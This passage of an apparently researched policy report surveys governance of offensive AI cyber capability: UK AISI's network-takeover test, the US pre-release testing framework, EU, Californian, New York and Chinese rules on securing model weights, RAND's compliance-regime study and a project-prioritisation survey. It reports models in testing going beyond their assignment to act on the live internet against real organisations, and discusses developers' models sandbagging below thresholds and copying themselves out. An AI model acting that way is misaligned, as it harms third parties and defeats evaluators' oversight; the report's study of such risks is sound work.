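Two other features of the range made the task easier. The institute had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. But the task was harder in other ways, because the network had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems, which give attackers a way into many real companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*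 reports Haigh's view that the range may be more secure than many live networks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the router error alone did not make the range easy. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. The successful models might also have done better with these changes, and Thesis9 quotes the institute's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

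In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh argues that the pace of progress changes the risk for every organisation, and he advises firms to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He accepts that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a good security team. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

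### What it changed at OpenAI

OpenAI has its own public threshold for dangerous cyber ability, called "Critical". A model meets it if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also meets it if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in November, two weeks before UK AISI published. The test supports that rating under the second definition but has little bearing on the first, because it involved one simulated company rather than many real critical systems.

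The company released the model anyway, with tighter limits on riskier cyber requests and extra vetting for people who want broader access. UK AISI works by agreement, so it could inform this decision but not veto it. Its findings may have had more influence on the prime minister, Andy Burnham. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that he received them before he called for a clear line to keep AI under human control.

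### Keeping the model inside the test

A model that can take over a network may also escape the network where officials test it. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

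The institute published some of its prompts, which told the models to imagine that they were experts in a hacking contest. The security expert Bruce Schneier examined these prompts. Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the AI went beyond its assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions." Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the trouble, but testers should not depend on them, just as firms should not depend on a prompt to protect customer records.

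Private testers have had the same problem. A day later, a configuration error let models at Irregular reach the internet, where they attacked a real website as if it were part of the exercise. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions under which they must stop a test.

UK AISI ran Zero Energy offline after changing its security arrangements, but those changes did not stop a router error. The error did no harm because it only let the models move around inside a sealed simulation, but a similar error at the simulation's outer boundary would have let them out. The institute plans stronger isolation in the next version.

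In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, based partly on CAISI's experience testing frontier models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says the practices include notifying the government and confirming that agents are contained before work resumes.

### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after release. Together with UK AISI, it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

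By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a substantial number for a small unit. The total is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was, because a set of chemistry questions and a two-day attack on a network would each count as one evaluation. To judge the work, an outsider would need to know which model versions CAISI tested, how much computing power it allowed and what the developers changed afterwards.

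Some of its results are public. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber ability. CAISI also works with outside firms on new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The data company Scale AI tested about 30 models on it, and the best model answered about 67% of the questions correctly. When models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually still answered it.

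CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Despite its experience, it does not decide which models count as dangerous under the government's newest scheme.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The June 2026 order that created the vulnerability clearinghouse also set out a way to test models before release. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the process, in consultation with NIST and others.

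The first part is a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Officials use it to set a threshold, and a model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

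The order covers only cyber ability, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The second part is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose trusted partners. These organisations get the model before general release so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. Some rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities may be candidates, since the order says elsewhere that such operators should get help with these tools.

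The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 March 2027, officials could start testing it as early as 30 January. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access, and it does not specify how long partners should have the model before everyone else.

Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. A covered model can go on sale whatever its test results, so designation mostly affects who gets early access to it.

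### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished.

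There is therefore no public list of the developers or trusted partners that take part. The closest thing is the list of signatories to a separate agreement, the administration's AI accord. Early in December, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss it. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. Signing the accord does not show that a company gives the NSA its models before release, though some companies probably do both.

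### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

The NSA director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, stresses that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST. A developer that disagrees with a designation has no published rule to cite. The order names nobody to hear an appeal, and it creates no rights companies could enforce against the government in court.

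The NSA also has an interest in where the threshold is set. Models that find software flaws are useful for spying, and a low threshold would let the agency see more of them early.

One argument for the NSA's role is that it knows better than most agencies what foreign attackers can already do, and so whether a new model would add to that. It must also consult other officials, although they all work for the same president. A stronger argument is that the decision has little effect at present, since a designated developer can still refuse access and release its model. If a later law attached penalties to designation, the lack of an appeal would become a much more serious problem.

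### A scheme that developers can decline

A developer that expects a bad result might refuse pre-release testing, which would leave the most worrying models untested. The NSA needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, but once the model is on the market, it can rent or download it like anyone else. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight because the order tells the agency to run its benchmark regardless, but this is true only after release.

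A refusal therefore removes the government's head start. For a rented model, the loss may be bearable because the developer can add safeguards later. It is much worse for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

The British experience is mildly encouraging because OpenAI voluntarily let the government test its strongest model without safeguards. But OpenAI has a reputation to protect and sells to governments, so its cooperation is weak evidence that a developer without those incentives would agree.

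### Choosing the trusted partners

A bank that can use a covered model to search its software for flaws a month before a competitor will be the safer of the two when criminals get similar tools. A security company with early access could also win customers from its rivals. The order gives no criteria for choosing which firms get early access, so a firm that misses out cannot tell whether it was too small, too insecure or unknown to officials.

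Keeping the group of partners small reduces the risk of a leak. If each partner has an independent 1% chance of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 partners and about 39% with 50. A small utility that needs the most help may also be the easiest to break into. Officials could instead give access to a well-defended contractor that serves many utilities.

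The government could publish its criteria for partners, such as a certain level of security and a certain number of people served, without naming the partners.

### What secrecy protects

Much of the argument over the framework treats secrecy as a single choice, but the government has several things to publish or withhold.

| Item | Reason to withhold it | Reason to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers could train models to pass or fail them, and they might reveal the NSA's own methods | Outsiders could find mistakes |
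| Threshold | A developer could aim to stay just below it | Developers could prepare, and outsiders could check that officials apply it evenly |
| Criteria for partners | Officials lose some discretion | Firms that miss out could apply or object |
| Names of partners | Thieves would know whom to attack | The public could spot favouritism |
| Results | Criminals would learn which models to seek out | Defenders could prepare |

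The case for withholding the tasks is strong. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions that no model has seen. Scale has an interest in this argument because it builds such tests, but the problem is well established. If next year's models were trained on Zero Energy's full design, their success on it would be much weaker evidence of their ability.

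Secret tests also prevent outsiders from checking the test conditions. For Zero Energy, UK AISI published the router error, the missing security team and the disabled password protection. Without those details, a board reading that a model had beaten the hardest range in every run would have drawn a more alarming conclusion than the evidence supports. If the NSA's benchmark contained a similar error, only the NSA and the people it chose to tell could notice it.

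The other argument for the government's approach is speed. A public consultation could take months, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports a UK AISI estimate that, by February, the length of the cyber tasks that models complete alone was doubling in under five months. Officials who consulted for a year might publish a threshold that every new model exceeded. This justifies writing the framework quickly and in private, but it is a poor reason for keeping the finished document secret, because releasing it would take no extra time.

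### Outside assessors and public thresholds

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends strengthening the order by having assessors from outside government check the evidence. It argues that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on "institutional faith".

Capable assessors exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is consistent with Zero Energy and comes from different tests, which makes both more credible. But Irregular did the work with OpenAI, and a firm that depends on developers for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The auditors promised under the AI accord will have the same incentive, because each company hires its own.

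An assessor paid and assigned by the government would be more independent of the developer but less independent of the government. For the NSA's benchmark, assessors would also need security clearances. They could then repeat a sample of the tests and state publicly whether the NSA had followed its own rules, without describing the tasks. A handful of assessors would be better than an open market, because each one adds another place from which a model could leak or escape, as the accident at Irregular showed.

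Another idea is to publish the threshold but keep the tests classified. OpenAI's definition of Critical shows that a developer can describe a dangerous ability in a sentence without revealing any test. Officials could be more exact, for instance by covering any model that takes over a hardened network in at least half its runs, without human help or safeguards, for less than $10,000 a run. Both Astra models would probably qualify and GPT-5.6 Sol would not, though a court or developer could still dispute what "hardened" means.

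A public threshold makes it easier for a developer to keep a model just below it. Testers would have to check for deliberate underperformance, and they could vary the hidden tasks so that nobody knew exactly where the threshold fell in practice. They would also have to revise the threshold often. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows more than fivefold in a year, and a threshold set this December would soon cover almost every new model.

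## Choosing between voluntary standards and binding rules

A developer can decline the US testing scheme and still sell its model. A government that wants more than voluntary cooperation can use other policy tools, but each works only under certain conditions.

### Six instruments and what they need

| Instrument | What the state does | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Publishes advice | Readers with the staff and money to follow it |
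| Procurement condition | Buys only from firms that meet a standard | Firms that want the contract |
| Transparency duty | Makes firms publish security plans or report incidents | Readers who can recognise a bad plan and make the firm regret it |
| Audited standard | Sets requirements and has someone check them | An agreed standard and enough competent assessors |
| Licence | Forbids an activity without permission | A clear definition of the activity and the power to stop it |
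| Liability | Lets victims or prosecutors sue after harm | Someone who can trace the harm, and a defendant who can pay |

Guidance helps organisations that want to be secure but don't know how. In its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reports that most of the public bodies it surveyed had some policies and basic controls, but few had monitoring specific to their AI systems. They also struggled to find skilled staff and wanted practical help, such as a checklist of baseline controls. Guidance does much less for a firm that knows what to do but has decided it costs too much.

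Liability works better for some harms than for others. In California's case against OpenAI, logs connect the company's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. If a thief copied a model's weights and used them in an attack a year later, the victim would have to identify the model, trace it to its source, and show that better security would have prevented the theft. Few victims could do that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer only a weak reason to protect its weights.

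Several sets of rules often apply to the same system. An Irish hospital that uses AI to sort patients may have to comply with the EU AI Act for the system, data-protection law for the patients' records, and the NIS2 Directive, an EU law on the cyber security of essential services, for the whole organisation.

### The arguments for and against compulsion

The main argument for binding rules is that a firm ignores losses that others bear. In the earlier spending calculation, the budget that was best for everyone left the firm $4.7 million worse off than the budget it would choose for itself. A fine closes that gap only if its amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is at least $4.7 million. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be at least $47 million. If they catch more offenders by checking more firms, a smaller fine has the same effect.

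Compulsion can also help firms that would like to spend more on security, because it binds their rivals too.

One argument against binding rules is that they quickly become outdated. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its strictest category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for the AI Act, assumed that the duties for this category would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years, many of them far behind the most advanced models.

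Rules can also reward paperwork. A firm may complete a 100-item checklist without ever asking how someone would attack the firm. Legislators can reduce both problems by prescribing a result, such as keeping thieves away from dangerous chemicals, and leaving the method to the firm. A university that stores such chemicals in one building could then lock it instead of fencing the campus. But someone has to judge whether the lock is good enough, and a small firm may not have anyone who can write the security plan.

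### RAND's study of compliance regimes

The best comparison of how such rules have worked in other industries is RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). It examines US security regimes that cover private organisations, including nuclear operators, chemical plants and health-care providers. The report counts seven regimes, though its overview lists eight. The researchers chose cases that differed in who led the regime, what it protected and whether firms had to take part. They reviewed earlier research and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cyber security between January and March 2025.

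Voluntary standards and binding rules are both meant to give firms a financial reason to improve their security. They can make good security more profitable, for instance by helping firms qualify for government contracts, or make poor security more expensive through fines, lost licences or bad publicity.

| Regime | Carrot or stick | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | An operator needs a licence, which the regulator can suspend or revoke | The regulator directs inspections at plants with repeated or serious problems |
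| Chemical plants | High-risk sites had to meet 18 security outcomes | Officials did not update the cyber guidance for over a decade, and the legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Health care | Fines, and a public list of breaches that affect more than 500 people | The regulator relied on self-assessment, then found widespread failures when it began audits |
| Defence contractors | Only firms that comply can keep contracts | Firms vouched for themselves, and audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic controls |
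| Electricity | Voluntary standards at first, with penalties after a 2005 law | Some firms had not fully followed the voluntary standards |
| Payment cards | An industry body certifies firms | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses got certificates |
| Cloud services for government | Only authorised suppliers can sell to federal agencies | Delays led some agencies to use services without authorisation |

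The eighth regime protects classified information. A security manager told the researchers that its detailed rules were easy to follow because they left little room for interpretation. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid.

Electricity is the clearest case for binding rules. The industry's own body asked Congress for the power to penalise firms because it could not make all of them follow its standards. The health-care and defence cases suggest that binding rules also need checks. Their rules were binding from the start, but many firms broke them while nobody checked. In response, the Defense Department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they win a contract.

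The study is therefore better evidence for independent checking than for compulsion alone. The checking also has to be competent, as the payment-card certificates show. Regulators rarely used their harshest penalties and usually first gave firms a deadline to correct the problem.

Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regimes produce the best security, because little information about firms' security performance is public. An audit can show that more contractors use two-step logins, but not how many break-ins this prevented. The researchers also interviewed few people then working at AI companies, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

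### What carries over to AI

AI regulators would have a large advantage because they would have few firms to watch. The US health-privacy law covers more than a million organisations, and its regulator at one point had only 60 investigators. If each investigator examined one organisation a week, covering them all would take over 300 years. With 15 frontier developers, a team of the same size could assign four investigators to each company full-time.

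Enforcing binding rules takes people who understand AI, and governments struggle to hire them. The chairs of the EU code wanted the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the most capable models, to expand its safety unit to 100 staff. They pointed to UK AISI, which had no rules to enforce but had hired experts by paying much more than usual for technical talent and sending recruiters to California.

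Model weights have no equivalent of the agreed standards that made card payments easy to audit. Card processors handle similar data in similar ways, so one list of controls suits most of them. Frontier developers draw on a patchwork of standards, and RAND's experts disagree about the highest security levels. A regulator could prescribe basic measures, such as encryption, and require only a result where security is harder to achieve, such as stopping a particular class of attacker from copying the weights.

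Mitch and colleagues sketch four approaches. The strictest is a law that sorts developers by the computing power they use for training. Those that train models with more than 10^26 calculations would have to defend against foreign states, and government red teams would test them. Every covered developer would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours. Example fines start at $100,000 for gaps in documentation and at $10 million for systemic failures, with perhaps $5 million more for each day until the developer fixes them.

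The other three approaches are milder. The government could authorise developers that sell to federal agencies, the industry could certify its own members, or government and industry could develop standards and share intelligence without requiring developers to meet the standards. The researchers rate the strictest approach highest for both security and burden on the industry, and voluntary cooperation lowest for both. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried any of the four approaches on AI developers.

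The industry-run scheme looks weak, judging by the study's own evidence. A certificate influences a developer only if losing it would hurt the developer's business, and customers who want the most capable model may buy it even if it is uncertified. The procurement scheme has a similar limit, because a developer with plenty of private customers can give up federal contracts. The case for a law to protect weights from a foreign state is therefore strong, provided that the law funds staff to check compliance.

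### The law in December 2026

Some of these approaches are already law, although governments have combined them in different ways.

| Rules | Who is covered | Security required | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Mainly providers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring, or in regulated products | An "appropriate" level throughout the system's life | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
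| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (in force) | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations | "Adequate" protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations with annual revenue over $500 million | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, which the developer must follow | No routine audit; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
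| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers, much as in California | A published framework, much as in California | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| UK code of practice | Any developer or operator of AI that chooses to follow it | Baseline practices under 13 principles | Nobody, unless a customer asks | None |
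| China, generative AI measures (in force) | Providers of services to the public | Security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to guard against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary says that technical solutions should fit the system's risks and context. The duty was due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators' reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities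 and assessment procedures.

The delay supports the argument that rules need standards and assessors before they can work. It also leaves a gap that will remain after the new dates pass, because a hiring system already on the market on 2 December 2027 falls under the security duty only if its design later changes significantly. A provider could therefore avoid the duty by selling early and keeping the old design, even if a redesign would make the system safer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

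Even with more time, firms will have to work out what "appropriate" means. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the Act's security provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They want the new standards to bring the legal terms closer to those used in machine-learning research.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure. The AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Employees can also report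 violations to it securely, which matters because outsiders rarely see how a company stores its model weights.

A developer can use the code of practice to show that it complies with the EU AI Act until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which would give firms that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. Signing is voluntary, but as an incentive the European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which makes its demands more predictable. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code went far beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to provide adequate security and prove it another way.

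California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A large developer decides how to protect its model weights, publishes a framework describing this, and then has to follow it. New York's amended law takes a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework that draws on SB 53 and the EU code, so a developer could use one document as the basis for both.

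The maximum fines differ greatly. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the EU's 3% is €600 million. A 1% chance of paying that has an expected cost of €6 million, which is more than the gap in the spending example. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be less than the gap even if the state caught every offender, unless it could prove several violations. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so bad publicity may influence developers more than the fine in both places.

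Britain started with guidance when DSIT, the government's technology department, proposed a voluntary code in 2024 that would become the basis of a global standard. The code, published in 2025, assigns each provision to the people responsible for carrying it out. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) summarises one principle as making developers responsible for the audit trail, and developers and system operators jointly responsible for threat analysis.

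Much of the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (ETO AGORA) would be familiar to the firm with the e-mail assistant. Under the code, an AI system should get only the permissions it needs on other systems, and a firm that uses an outside supplier should check that the supplier follows the code. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* adds practical examples for firms that don't know where to start.

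The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Buyers can now write this voluntary standard into contracts, which makes it binding on their suppliers. Meeting the standard does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act, because only a harmonised standard gives a firm a presumption of conformity.

China's main rules for generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services for the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to assess the service's security and register its algorithm. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessment should cover, which is largely unlawful or harmful content in training data and answers. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a provider that ignores it would find it harder to satisfy the regulator. China has no general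 AI law, but in November 2026 its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

### What a developer must prove about its model weights

Suppose a developer has trained a model but not yet released it, and keeps copies of the weights in three data centres. The developer has to prove different things about the security of the weights depending on where it does business.

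In the EU, a developer that follows the code starts by identifying the attackers it intends to stop, taking into account the model's capabilities. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code cites RAND's report on model weights as guidance developers can measure their security against, but it does not require every developer to plan for foreign intelligence services or reach a fixed security level.

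The developer then has to take a list of measures or justify alternatives that achieve the same aims:

- It keeps a register of every device and place that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device.
- It encrypts stored weights as appropriate and decrypts them only in temporary memory for legitimate use.
- It limits how much data can leave through any interface to the weights, and reviews at least every six months who and what may use one.
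- It checks the backgrounds of staff who could get access, and isolates models so that they cannot copy themselves out.

The developer describes all this in a report to the AI Office, due by the time the model goes on the market. If the office accepts a short interim version, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later. By then, the weights may have been worth stealing for months. Although the security measures apply throughout development, the AI Office may not learn how well a developer carried them out until the riskiest period is over.

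The report also relies heavily on the developer's own account. The code requires regular outside security reviews only if the company's internal expertise is inadequate, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is. The health-care and defence cases suggest that some developers will overrate their own expertise. The AI Office can ask for more evidence, but it has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

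The EU duty ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The code also exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, as Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC estimates, the code could allow a developer to stop protecting a model about half a year after finishing it. Customers still using the model would then be exposed to an attacker who plants a backdoor in it.

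In California, the developer has to show that it published its security practices for unreleased weights and followed them. The law sets no minimum, so a company that promises only what RAND calls SL2, which doesn't cover insider threats, can comply by delivering SL2. A company that promises SL4 but delivers SL3 breaks the law, even though its security is much better. Lawyers therefore have a reason to keep promises vague. Developers may also remove details from the published version to protect their security, so outsiders may not be able to compare companies on the points that matter most.

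New York will require much the same from January. In Britain, the developer doesn't have to prove anything to the government. The code calls for proportionate protection of confidential weights, and only a customer with a contract can insist on seeing evidence. In China, the developer would mainly have to show that its training data and the model's answers meet the content rules. The national standard builds on a 2024 document that also tells providers to keep training computers separate from those that serve users, which would make some thefts harder.

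If someone steals a model's weights, a developer that follows the EU code has to tell the AI Office within five days of learning about the theft. In California, the theft is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the state might not hear of it until someone uses the model to hurt people.

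## Deciding where money and people go across the field

A law can require a developer to protect its model weights, but someone still has to invent the hardware, write the standards and train the assessors. Many of these projects would help the whole field, so no single firm has enough reason to pay for them. Governments and foundations that do pay have to choose between very different projects, such as a tamper-proof chip for model weights and a shared glossary.

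A funder comparing projects needs to estimate how much each one would improve security, how hard it would be and how many other groups are already working on it. Gekker and colleagues collected all three estimates for the AI security agenda they published in July 2026.

### How 68 projects got their scores

The researchers invited 30 people to early interviews, and five took part. The researchers used these interviews to draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects and, after the researchers merged duplicates, rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, counting coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money. Two researchers searched public sources for existing work with the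 same aim, leaving out student projects and others too small to make much progress.

Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They chose these values to match the wording the participants had seen. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, and a 1 counts against a project. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

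The "+1" stands for the new project. If three groups are already working on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the benefit. This is a fair guess when we know nothing about the groups, but it suits some projects better than others. For example, a second chip design is useful if attackers break the first, but adding a glossary that defines terms differently from an existing one could add to the confusion.

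### The chip, the glossary and one person's vote

The chip scored 35.54 for importance and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, while the glossary scored 15.20 and 0.51. Gekker and colleagues do not print the effort ratings or the number of existing efforts, but dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is about 1,200 for the chip and 30 for the glossary. The glossary is roughly 17 times as cost-effective because the chip is more than twice as important but about 40 times as difficult or crowded.

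One glossary provides nearly all the benefit and leaves the weights no safer, so a funder should not conclude from this that 17 glossaries are as good as a chip. Cost-effectiveness is a good guide to what a small budget should buy first. A government that can afford both projects also needs the importance score, to see which large problems would remain after the cheap work is done.

The top entry on cost-effectiveness is a resource hub, a free public collection of security tools, guidance and training materials. Its importance score is only 8.75. The printed average and spread fit just one set of ratings from 12 people: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. After conversion, the average is

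(100 + 10 + 5 × 1 + 4 × 0 − 10) / 12 = 8.75.

The formula's denominator is about 3.82, and 8.75 / 3.82 gives the published cost-effectiveness score of 2.29. If the one person who gave the hub a 5 had given it a 4, the average would have been 1.25 and the score 0.33. The hub would have fallen from first place to outside the top ten.

The hub's low difficulty is a stronger reason to build it. With the unconverted ratings, which average 2.75, the hub would score 0.72 and still rank first among the 20 projects whose scores appear in the appendix. It could serve users like the Irish public bodies that wanted a checklist of baseline controls.

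### Two top tens with little in common

| Rank | Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | Resource hub | 2.29 |
| 2 | Sharing of threat information and incidents | 46.75 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 1.27 |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | Playbooks for responding to incidents | 1.00 |
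| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects data and weights while a chip uses them | 42.73 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Threat models of AI attacking the systems that host it | 0.65 |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | Sharing of threat information and incidents | 0.59 |
| 7 | Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies | 36.83 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
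| 8 | Tamper-proof module for weights | 35.54 | Analysis of how AI abilities could harm society | 0.53 |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | 35.20 | Shared glossary | 0.51 |
| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | Government background checks for sensitive staff | 0.48 |

The first list contains most of the hardware, long-term research and government action, while the second consists mainly of documents. A deterrence strategy would state how the United States would respond, for instance with sanctions, if another country stole or sabotaged AI assets. Only the government can adopt such a strategy, while a small foundation could pay for the hub. The lists therefore differ partly because of who is choosing.

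Documents can also take more effort than they seem to. A few experts can write an incident playbook, but it helps only if companies rehearse it and give someone the authority to follow it. The effort ratings were supposed to include that work, but raters may have thought mostly about the writing, which is easier to picture.

Only information sharing and risk management for agents appear on both the importance and cost-effectiveness lists, and this overlap is partly a result of editing. Gekker and colleagues merged three projects on sharing, two from the importance list and one from the cost-effectiveness list. That freed a place on the importance list for the agent risk management framework, which had come eleventh. In the original scores, auditing is the only project in both top tens, ranking eighth on importance and second on cost-effectiveness, with a score of 1.74 on the latter. The published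 table of cost-effective projects omits it because it already appears on the importance list.

Auditing therefore has the strongest case for being both important and good value. Apart from the workshop, RAND's study of compliance regimes also supports auditing, with evidence for independent checking.

### A small panel and authors with something to sell

Participants could skip projects, so some scores come from fewer than 14 people. Nine rated the deterrence strategy, and four of them gave it a 5. Its plain average was 4.0, lower than that of six other projects in the original top ten. It ranks first only because the conversion gives so much weight to a 5.

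There is a case for that weighting, because if a few projects matter far more than the rest, an ordinary average hides them, and someone who gives a 5 may know something the others don't. But a handful of enthusiasts can then decide the ranking. Experts' ratings of a project typically differed from its average by about 0.9 points on the original scale, so an average from 12 people has a standard error of about a quarter of a point. The plain averages in the top ten run only from 3.8 to 4.4, so a second workshop might well put the same ten projects in a different order.

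Commercial interests are another reason for caution. The three authors from Irregular disclose an interest in four of the final 18 priorities: red-teaming specifications, auditing protocols, security standards and public-private partnerships. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for overseeing AI agents, and several recommendations could expand its market.

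RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers with no financial stake in the outcome and asked them whether the method could favour the interested parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Such a review can catch a biased argument, but it is less able to correct for bias in who took part. The organisers recruited participants through professional networks, and people who work in security may sincerely overestimate how much security everyone needs. A funder can trust the recommendation on auditing more than the one on red-teaming specifications, because outside evidence supports auditing.

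### What 272 experts fear, and whom they hold responsible

A larger survey starts from possible harms instead of projects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own.

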